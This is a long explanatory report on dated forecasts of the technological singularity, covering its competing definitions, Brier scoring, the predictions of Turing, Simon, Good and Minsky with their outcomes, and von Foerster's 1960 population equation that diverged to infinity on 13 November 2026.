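# Predicting the date of the technological singularity: what physicists and computer scientists said, and how their forecasts have fared

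## What the singularity means and how a dated prediction is judged

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which humans can no longer predict or control machine intelligence, or technological growth in general. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Physicists borrowed it for the centre of a black hole, and the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

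Since 1950 many people, mostly computer scientists and a few physicists, have predicted a date for the singularity or something close to it. Some of those dates have passed. Whether the forecasters were right depends on what they said would happen, and not all of them predicted the same event.

### Four meanings of one word

The most literal meaning is a formula that becomes infinite on a particular date. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. A quantity that grows 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and on any date you care to name it is large but finite. Hyperbolic growth is different, because the percentage rate itself rises with size. In the simplest case the speed of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity:

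dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(k(T − t))

T is a fixed date, and the denominator of the fraction approaches zero as t approaches T. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next takes 16 and the one after that takes 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. Mathematicians call T a finite-time singularity. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist by training, fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960. No real population or economy can become infinite, so the curve has to fail before T, but we can test how long actual growth follows it.

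The intelligence explosion is an argument about what machines could do, and it doesn't depend on a growth curve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good had sketched the idea earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to such machines, and that either utopia or extermination would follow.

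Good's argument establishes that a loop exists, but its weak point is the size of each step. Suppose every improvement makes possible a further improvement r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total never passes 2. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. The value of r is an empirical question on which people still disagree, and it may differ from one loop to another. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs new chip factories as well. Training a new model is much quicker than building a factory, so two people who both expect an explosion can reasonably expect it to happen at very different speeds.

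For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the singularity is a limit on foresight. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his analogy, people could predict what a superhuman intelligence would do about as well as animals can predict what people do. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, faster progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. He saw AI as one possible route to it, but computer networks might also "wake up", people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the brain.

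Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, uses "singularity" to mean a merger of people and machines. In "The Six Epochs", the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, at the end of which no distinction remains between human and machine. He wrote that growth rates stay finite and only look vertical to a person without enhancements. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that the word is a metaphor. He also expects people to enhance their own minds fast enough to keep up, which would make Vinge's wall much less of a problem.

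People often mix these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that their strong forms contradict each other. A forecaster who extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099 is denying that superhuman minds make the future unpredictable. The forecaster is also denying that such minds would speed up progress, since the trend continues as though human engineers were still doing the work. Yudkowsky's complaint seems right, and it implies that a smooth curve can be used to date the arrival of superhuman machines but is a poor guide to anything after it.

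### Why most of the dates are about human-level AI

Good's argument starts with a sufficiently clever machine. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought it would come shortly after a machine equal to a person. Kurzweil gives separate dates for a machine that people cannot tell from a human in conversation (2029) and for the merger (2045). In all three accounts human-level AI, a machine that matches people across most intellectual work, comes first or sets off the rest. Somebody could also conceivably observe its arrival, but not the moment the future became unpredictable. So most dated predictions, including many with "singularity" in the title, are predictions of human-level AI.

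Surveys of researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but the wording varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, gives two definitions: machines that outperform humans at every task, and machines that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. A machine could easily meet the second standard years before the first.

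Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which the survey defined by occupations instead of tasks, was 2116, 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it visibly affects society. They cite electric power as a precedent for a long delay, since productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They add that software spreads much faster. So a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

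Whether a dated forecast is right depends on which event it predicts. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine in 2029 that matches people at most intellectual work, and progress then continues at about its old pace. A forecast of human-level AI for 2029 would be correct, a forecast of an intelligence explosion for 2029 would be wrong, and a forecast of a merger in 2045 would still be open. The same problem arises with a claim that OpenAI's Sam Altman made in July 2026. He said that the singularity was under way, and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim is false if the singularity means a formula reaching infinity, because an exponential curve is finite at every date. If it means Good's loop, the claim might be true, depending on how much of the work of designing new AI the machines now do.

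### Scoring a forecast

Once the event is clearly defined, the next problem is how to score the forecast. Meteorologists faced this problem first. Glenn Brier (1950) noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster stated and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

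Suppose that in 1970 one person gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2000 and another gives it 30%. It does not arrive by then. The first scores 0.8² = 0.64 and the second 0.3² = 0.09.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

(Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every figure.)

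Squaring the error penalizes misplaced confidence, and it gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 30% and says 30% can expect an average score of 0.21. If the same person says 80% to get press coverage, the expected score worsens to 0.46.

Most of the famous predictions do not include a probability. "By 2000" might mean certainty or a hunch. "More probable than not" means only that the probability was above 50%, so the squared error for a miss is above 0.25. Survey medians do include a probability, such as an even chance by 2047, but only for one date. If the machine arrives in 2031, we also need to know what chance the respondents gave to 2031.

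Calibration is judged over many forecasts. A person is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is valuable but not sufficient. If half of a hundred possible events happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who says 90% on fifty of them and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

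Forecasters rarely make hundreds of singularity predictions because the forecast horizon, the number of years between making a prediction and the predicted date, is usually long. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2045 has a horizon of forty years, so a forecaster working at that range would see perhaps one result in a career.

A single result is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 80% will be wrong one time in five. In the example of the two people of 1970, the failure was 3.5 times as likely if the 30% forecaster had the right probability (0.7 against 0.2), so an observer who began with equal trust in both should now favour the cautious one by 3.5 to 1. That is useful evidence, but not conclusive. Ten independent questions with the same result would push the odds past 250,000 to 1. However, twenty people who all predicted human-level AI by 2000 do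 not supply twenty independent questions, because they were all wrong about the same event. A correct prediction should be treated with the same caution, because if enough people name enough different years, somebody will name the right one.

### Dates that have not come due

A forecast that something will happen by 2045 can be proved right early, but it cannot be proved wrong until 2045 is over. This makes the historical record easy to misread. Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted arrival date that passes will have been too early. Someone who predicted 2000 has already been proved wrong, but it is too soon to say that of someone who predicted 2060. We should therefore expect all the expired dates to be misses, whether forecasters as a group were hopeless or rather good. People who said "never" cannot be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives.

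Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as the weakest kind of evidence, because the event had not occurred when they wrote and nobody had a track record of predicting it. Some partial tests are still possible.

Interim milestones are the most direct way to judge a forecast before its date arrives. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter predicts hardware as powerful as the brain first, then software models of human intelligence, then convincing conversation. Vinge described what failure would look like, which is less common. He wrote that if the singularity was not coming, improvements in computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Missing such a milestone hurts a forecast more than meeting it helps, because chips could keep improving for decades without anyone working out how to write the software.

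Forecasts can also be tested before the outcome is known, by checking whether forecasters agree. If half of a group says 2030 and the other half says 2080, their average error will be at least 25 years, whatever the true date. Agreement proves much less than disagreement, because forecasters who read the same papers and socialize together can all be wrong together. Sarma and colleagues warn of correlated errors for roughly this reason.

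Finally, one can judge a dated prediction by the forecaster's success on related questions with shorter horizons. Superforecasters are people with a strong record on many scored questions, whatever their field. The Good Judgment Project, a research team under the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, identified them in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on geopolitical events months to a year ahead, and the team picked out the most accurate two per cent. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the team put its top performers into elite groups each year, and that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, two years running. If they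 had merely been lucky, their accuracy would have fallen back towards the average.

No one knows whether that skill extends to questions that take forty years to resolve. Superforecasters know how to forecast but mostly do not build AI, while AI researchers build AI but mostly lack forecasting skill. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more.

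### Who counts as a physicist

To compare physicists with computer scientists, this report classifies each person by their training and their main work. Where the two differ, it records both.

Forecasters' training and work often differ. Von Foerster trained in physics in Vienna, then spent most of his career at the University of Illinois, where he ran a laboratory for biological computing. Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, had a physics degree from Chicago and worked mainly on the theory of machine learning. Both trained as physicists, but their work was closer to computer science. Vinge had a doctorate in mathematics, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, and is best known for his novels. Kurzweil studied computer science at MIT and has worked mainly as an inventor, with a later post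 at Google, so he is a computer scientist by training but only loosely by work.

Very few physicists have published a date for the singularity, so reclassifying von Foerster and Solomonoff could change which profession looks better.

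## 1950 to 1972: the first dates from computing pioneers

The computing pioneers who first put dates on human-level AI had no degrees in computer science, because universities did not yet offer them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky trained as mathematicians. Herbert Simon trained in political science, and his collaborator Allen Newell's first degree was in physics. Their main work makes them all computer scientists. Critics of AI forecasting usually quote these men to show that the field has been too optimistic from the start.

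### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

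Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an ordinary interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes of questions. The machine therefore has to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) read the passage this way in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses the number, giving it as a 70% chance of fooling a person. An interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time, so Turing was predicting a machine that people could still usually detect.

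Turing argued first that no new kind of machine was necessary, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. The remaining tasks were to supply the storage and write the program. He wanted about a billion bits of storage, some 6,000 times the 165,000 or so in the Manchester computer he was using. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of code a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about a billion. He found this slow, and suggested building a simpler "child" machine and teaching it.

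Turing's storage forecast was right: an ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, of memory. But no program of that year could play the imitation game to his standard. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled a third of its judges, but this persona gave it an excuse for bad English and large gaps in knowledge.

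Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run better-controlled tests. In their 2024 experiment, interrogators chatted for five minutes with one partner each, and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, against 67% for real people. Their *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a design closer to Turing's. Each interrogator, either a student or a paid online participant, held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. The researchers told some of the language models to play a shy young person who knows internet slang.

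| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

Turing was right about the event, but the date he gave in his 50-year forecast was about 25 years too early. That is a respectable result, and better than any comparable forecast in this section. He also guessed well about the method, since language models learn from examples instead of having people write out their knowledge line by line.

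But passing at 30% means much less than people assumed. ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's statements into questions, came within seven percentage points of that threshold. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it played a character, although this made it no more intelligent. A five-minute test measures acting as well as ability, which is one reason Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor agreed on a much longer test for their later bet.

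### Simon and Newell's list

Simon and Newell were much bolder. On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh with a talk the two had prepared together, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem; and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that, within the same period, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

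Simon and Newell based their predictions on a few working programs and how fast these had appeared. Computers had so far handled problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, they said, while most of a manager's decisions are vaguer than that. They believed computers could tackle these vaguer problems using heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising options without guaranteeing an answer. With Cliff Shaw they had built the Logic Theorist, which used heuristics to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Elsewhere, one program played fair checkers, several played rudimentary chess, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the manner of Palestrina. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were still very few.

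The weakness of that inference became clear over the next fifteen years. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called the "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of anyone working in AI. A chess player has about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 900 possible sequences, and three moves by each side give more than 700 million. A program that works well on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly bigger one, and early success is weak evidence of how close machine intelligence is.

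**Chess.** Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost the deciding game of his match against IBM's Deep Blue on 11 May 1997, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. The prediction had come true thirty years late. It also mattered less than the early researchers expected, because Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else. The young scientists of the 1950s and 60s believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human thought, according to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in his review of old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

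No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967. Whether one has since depends on how much the machine has to do by itself and on what counts as important. In 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. The result was new and the program found the proof, but people had posed the question and few outside the specialty cared about it. The case was much clearer by 2026, when AI systems were solving research problems on their own. They solved most of a set of ten problems that mathematicians had previously held back from publication, within a week of the set's release.

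The music prediction is hard to score because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to be convinced, or how many. Simon told the 1957 audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music interesting, so on a lax reading the prediction was nearly true when he made it. On a stricter reading, the best early candidate is the composer David Cope's program, which wrote convincing pieces in the style of Bach and Chopin in the 1980s and 1990s. Critics disagreed about whether those pieces had any value of their own.

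**Psychology.** Simon and Newell got the date wrong even though they were predicting the behaviour of their own colleagues. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which might have been expected to adopt the idea early. As late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week of 1965–66, and staff spent 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. Even at Carnegie, where Simon taught, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed close to behaviourism. Psychologists widely adopted the idea that thinking is computation after personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, though it would be a stretch to say that most of their theories became programs.

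| Prediction for 1967 | True by 1967? | When it came true | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | No | 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem | No | 1996 on a generous reading, by 2026 on a strict one | 29 to 59 years |
| Music that critics value | Doubtful | 1980s or 1990s, disputed | 20 years or more |
| Psychological theories as programs | No | From the late 1970s, in part | 10 years or more |

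None of the four predictions came true on time, though the one about music perhaps deserves half credit. The chess and theorem predictions have since come true, and the other two have come true in some form. Someone who said in 1957 that computers would never do these things would have been more wrong, though it would have taken decades to find out.

The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the talk in a letter. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958) opens with mock advice to would-be prophets never to make a negative prediction. He thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words for machines. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took his charge to be that they were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They answered that they meant by the words exactly what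 people mean when they apply them to humans. Bellman had the stronger argument, because the list of predictions lacked careful definitions like I. J. Good's, and without them the music prediction cannot be scored.

### Any work that a man can do

Simon's other famous forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so it was due in either 1985 or 1980. It had not come true by either date, or by December 2026, when AI systems could do a great deal of desk work but no machine could do every manual job.

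Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. He listed work in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of unscripted problem-solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

Simon's technological claim means what it appears to mean, even in context. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people could keep jobs even if machines were able to do all of them, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to hire the secretary. Simon himself separated the two points with the words "technologically" and "economically". His list of jobs has held up much better than the technological claim. Michie explained in 1973 why physical work would be so hard to automate. Everyone has spent most of their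 waking life moving about and handling objects, so everyone is a grandmaster at it and nobody notices how difficult it is.

### Good and Minsky on machines cleverer than people

Muehlhauser tracked down the four dates that Good gave over eleven years. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within the next hundred years, a condition people tend to leave out, and Good called that only "odds on". In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of the intelligence explosion. In his 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine, he wrote that one was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years.

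In 1962 he argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only the last million or so on human forms. He inferred that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby would then cost many times more, but matching a baby Newton would add only a few per cent to that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

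None of what he predicted happened on time. The latest of his ranges ended in 2004, and by December 2026 no machine had met his 1965 definition of ultraintelligence. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his central estimate moved sixteen years later. Still, he gave ranges and something close to probabilities, and he changed his mind in public, when few of his contemporaries did any of these things.

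Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, made a vaguer forecast in 1961, when he was 33. He said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he predicted more definitely that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened by some point between 1992 and 1997. He cited as evidence existing programs that played games, learned to play them, and handled some algebra and ordinary language. American Heritage (2001) reports that by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

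The most extreme prediction attributed to Marvin Minsky is probably not his. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person* in *Life* magazine, quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching genius level its powers would be incalculable.

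Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In the 1990s he called it "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach got Turing's first name wrong and misspelled the name of the robot that the article was about. Bert Raphael, who worked on that robot, said Darrach described demonstrations that never took place, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The timetable also fits badly with the "generation" Minsky had written of three years earlier.

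The journalist John Horgan, who met Minsky in 1993, recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) a former associate's plea to ignore any outrageous remark that Minsky did not repeat three times. Minsky may therefore still have said something like the remark Darrach reported, without meaning it as a forecast. Either way, it should not count towards his record. The "give us 15 years" that Darrach attributed to other researchers should not count either, since it depends on the same reporter.

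### What other computer scientists expected

All of these dates come from a handful of founders. The earliest known poll of the field had very different results, which Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, published in his 1973 article. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose the next option, 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50.

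Most respondents therefore picked 50 years or more, which is also how Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) summarise the poll in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up, because the form offered nothing between 20 and 50. If everyone who picked 50 did that, the share expecting at least 50 years would drop from about 74% to 42%. The median date from the answers as given was 2022.

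The 27% had been proved wrong by 1992. Those who said more than 50 years had not been proved wrong by the end of 2022, and those who said 50 came closer than Simon, Good or Minsky. How close depends on the meaning of "adult human level", which the question did not define.

Little is known about how the poll was done. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* could not establish whether Michie ran it himself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the respondents were attending a lecture series at University College London, but the other accounts don't say this, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues may have been thinking of the lectures on which Michie based his article. The respondents gave no probabilities. Even so, sixty-odd answers to one question are better evidence of what a profession thought than a few striking sentences. AI Impacts counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the database that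 later researchers used to compare experts with everyone else.

The surviving quotations are therefore a poor sample of opinion in 1972. Only about a quarter of the field expected a short horizon, but that view is the one that gets repeated, often carelessly. American Heritage quotes Minsky as saying in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which looks like a garbled version of a line from the disputed *Life* article. Cautious statements from the same years are seldom quoted. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work in partnership for 15 years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

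The poll is weaker evidence about the years when Simon, Good and Minsky made their boldest claims, because by 1972 researchers had seen machine translation fail and had run into the combinatorial explosion, and some had changed their minds. One was John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In May 1972 McCarthy wrote that it might take five years or five hundred, because nobody had yet made the fundamental discoveries or even identified the problems. Powell (2023) found that McCarthy and Michie were among the researchers at a 1972 conference on Lake Como who predicted dangers from machine intelligence but put off doing anything about them until the technology was further along.

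Muehlhauser knows of no poll from before 1972, so a survey in 1960 might well have produced forecasts closer to Simon's. The founders knew the programs better than their colleagues did, but this did not help them predict dates. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop predicted that ten scientists would make significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. Armstrong and colleagues similarly judge that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time, but was wildly inaccurate.

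## 1960: a physicist's population equation and the date of 13 November 2026

Unlike Turing, Simon and Good, who started from what computers could do, the physicist Heinz von Foerster started from the number of people in the world. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population and extended it until the population became infinite, a mathematical singularity, on Friday 13 November 2026. The paper makes no predictions about machines, but later writers applied its mathematics to them, and its forecast is one of the few singularity forecasts that we can check against sixty years of data.

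### From births and deaths to a singularity

The derivation starts with the growth rate a, which is births minus deaths in a year, divided by the population N. The population then changes at the rate

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, the solution is the exponential N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the initial population, and N is finite on every date.

Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population grows, because animals in a confined space compete for food. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at N = a₀/a₁, and fruit flies in milk bottles follow it reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. Animals that cannot communicate well are one another's opponents, they argued, but people can form coalitions until the whole species plays as one team against nature. A bigger team may play better, so they let a rise with N:

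a = a₀N^(1/k)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

To solve it, put everything containing N on one side, so that N^(−1−1/k) dN = a₀ dt, and integrate. The result is kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t), where t₀ comes from the constant of integration. Solving for N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

This curve reaches infinity at t₀, just as the simplest hyperbolic curve (k = 1) does. The same is true for any positive k, however weakly growth depends on population.

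The equation also implies that the growth rate a equals k/(t₀ − t), so dividing k by the current growth rate gives the time left until the population becomes infinite. If k is 0.99 and the population is growing 1.5% a year, that is 66 years.

### Fitting the curve

The authors searched the literature for estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They discarded those that seemed to copy one another, which left 24. They then found the three constants by least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

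| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| t₀, the date of infinity | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The authors had introduced a as a "weak function" of N, which would make k large, but they found a k of almost exactly 1. This means that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, so the effect was not small. A teaching module by Smith and Moore has students repeat the fit and asks them to judge the size of the effect.

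The paper also misstates the doubling time. Its formula gives (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time left, which is 0.50 times the time left when k = 0.99, but the paper prints 0.445. The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion at the start of 1960. With 0.50, the next doubling takes 34 years, and the formula does give 5.6 billion in late 1993. With 0.445, it takes 30 years, but the formula gives only 5.0 billion by then. The error doesn't affect the date of infinity, but Shendruk (2026) may have repeated it in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, which gives a doubling time of about 30 years for 1960, matching the wrong constant.

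Von Foerster and colleagues were impressed by how stable the date was. They wrote that Charlemagne, with the equation and the population evidence of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated that their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last data point.

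That 4% is misleading. The extrapolation covers only 68 years, after nearly two thousand years of data, but the formula has the population doubling infinitely many times in those 68 years, compared with about five times between the year 1 and 1960. The data could not show whether people would go on behaving in the same way through the sixth doubling, let alone the twentieth.

The fit also depends on the accuracy of the population estimates available in 1960. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, and most modern estimates are roughly double that or more. The authors also calculated that the population was one person about 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed. They explained that their assumption about communication doesn't hold that far back, but they didn't consider that it might also fail in the future.

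### What the population did

According to Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021), the world population reached 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 7 billion in 2011. The table compares these figures, and United Nations figures for intermediate and later years, with the formula's value at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
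| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 12% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 13% too high |
| 2011 | 11.6 billion | 7.0 billion | 66% too high |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | more than 3 times too high |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 25 times too high |

The formula had only three constants, but it did well for about thirty years. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, noted that population was still ahead of the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *Science* had published follow-up articles in the meantime, including "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, both listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*. *Binary Population Growth Processes*,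 by the University of Oklahoma physicist Fowler (1983), also built on the idea that population grows in proportion to its own square. Between 2001 and 2020, several more physicists fitted curves of this kind to economic and evolutionary history.

But the total population was the wrong thing to check. The equation's distinctive claim is that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and that claim had already failed when the 1975 and 1987 articles appeared. The same milestones, with 8 billion in 2022, give these average growth rates:

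| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth per year by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974 to 1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987 to 2011 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 2011 to 2022 | 1.2% | 11% |

In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula predicted and rose above its curve. Growth then slowed while the formula's growth rate kept rising, and the curve caught up with the actual population in about 1993. In the meantime, anyone who looked only at totals would have thought the equation was working, although the acceleration it described had already ended.

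The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) makes the same point more simply in *News just in*. The population doubled from 2 to 4 billion in the 48 years to 1974, then doubled again to 8 billion in the 48 years to 2022. On von Foerster's curve, the second doubling should have taken about half as long as the first.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart reports that women had about five children on average in 1960 and about 2.2 in 2026, and that annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. She expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. DeGeurin (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) points out that in many countries the worry is now about too few births.

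Demographers and natural scientists argued about the equation from the time it appeared. The demographers tended to assume that populations become stable, while the natural scientists pointed out that the world's population had not done so in two thousand years. Population totals supported the natural scientists' view for a couple of decades, but the demographers were right that growth would slow.

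### How seriously the authors meant it

In a Newsweek article published on the day itself, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) asked two academics about the paper. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, said the day was chosen as a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He also pointed out that the paper's fine print gave an error of plus or minus five and a half years.

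The arithmetic supports Cohen. A date written as 2026.87 covers less than four days, including 13 November, but the stated error covers eleven years, or about 4,000 days, and the authors could have picked any of them. Von Foerster, who died in 2002, would have turned 115 on 13 November 2026.

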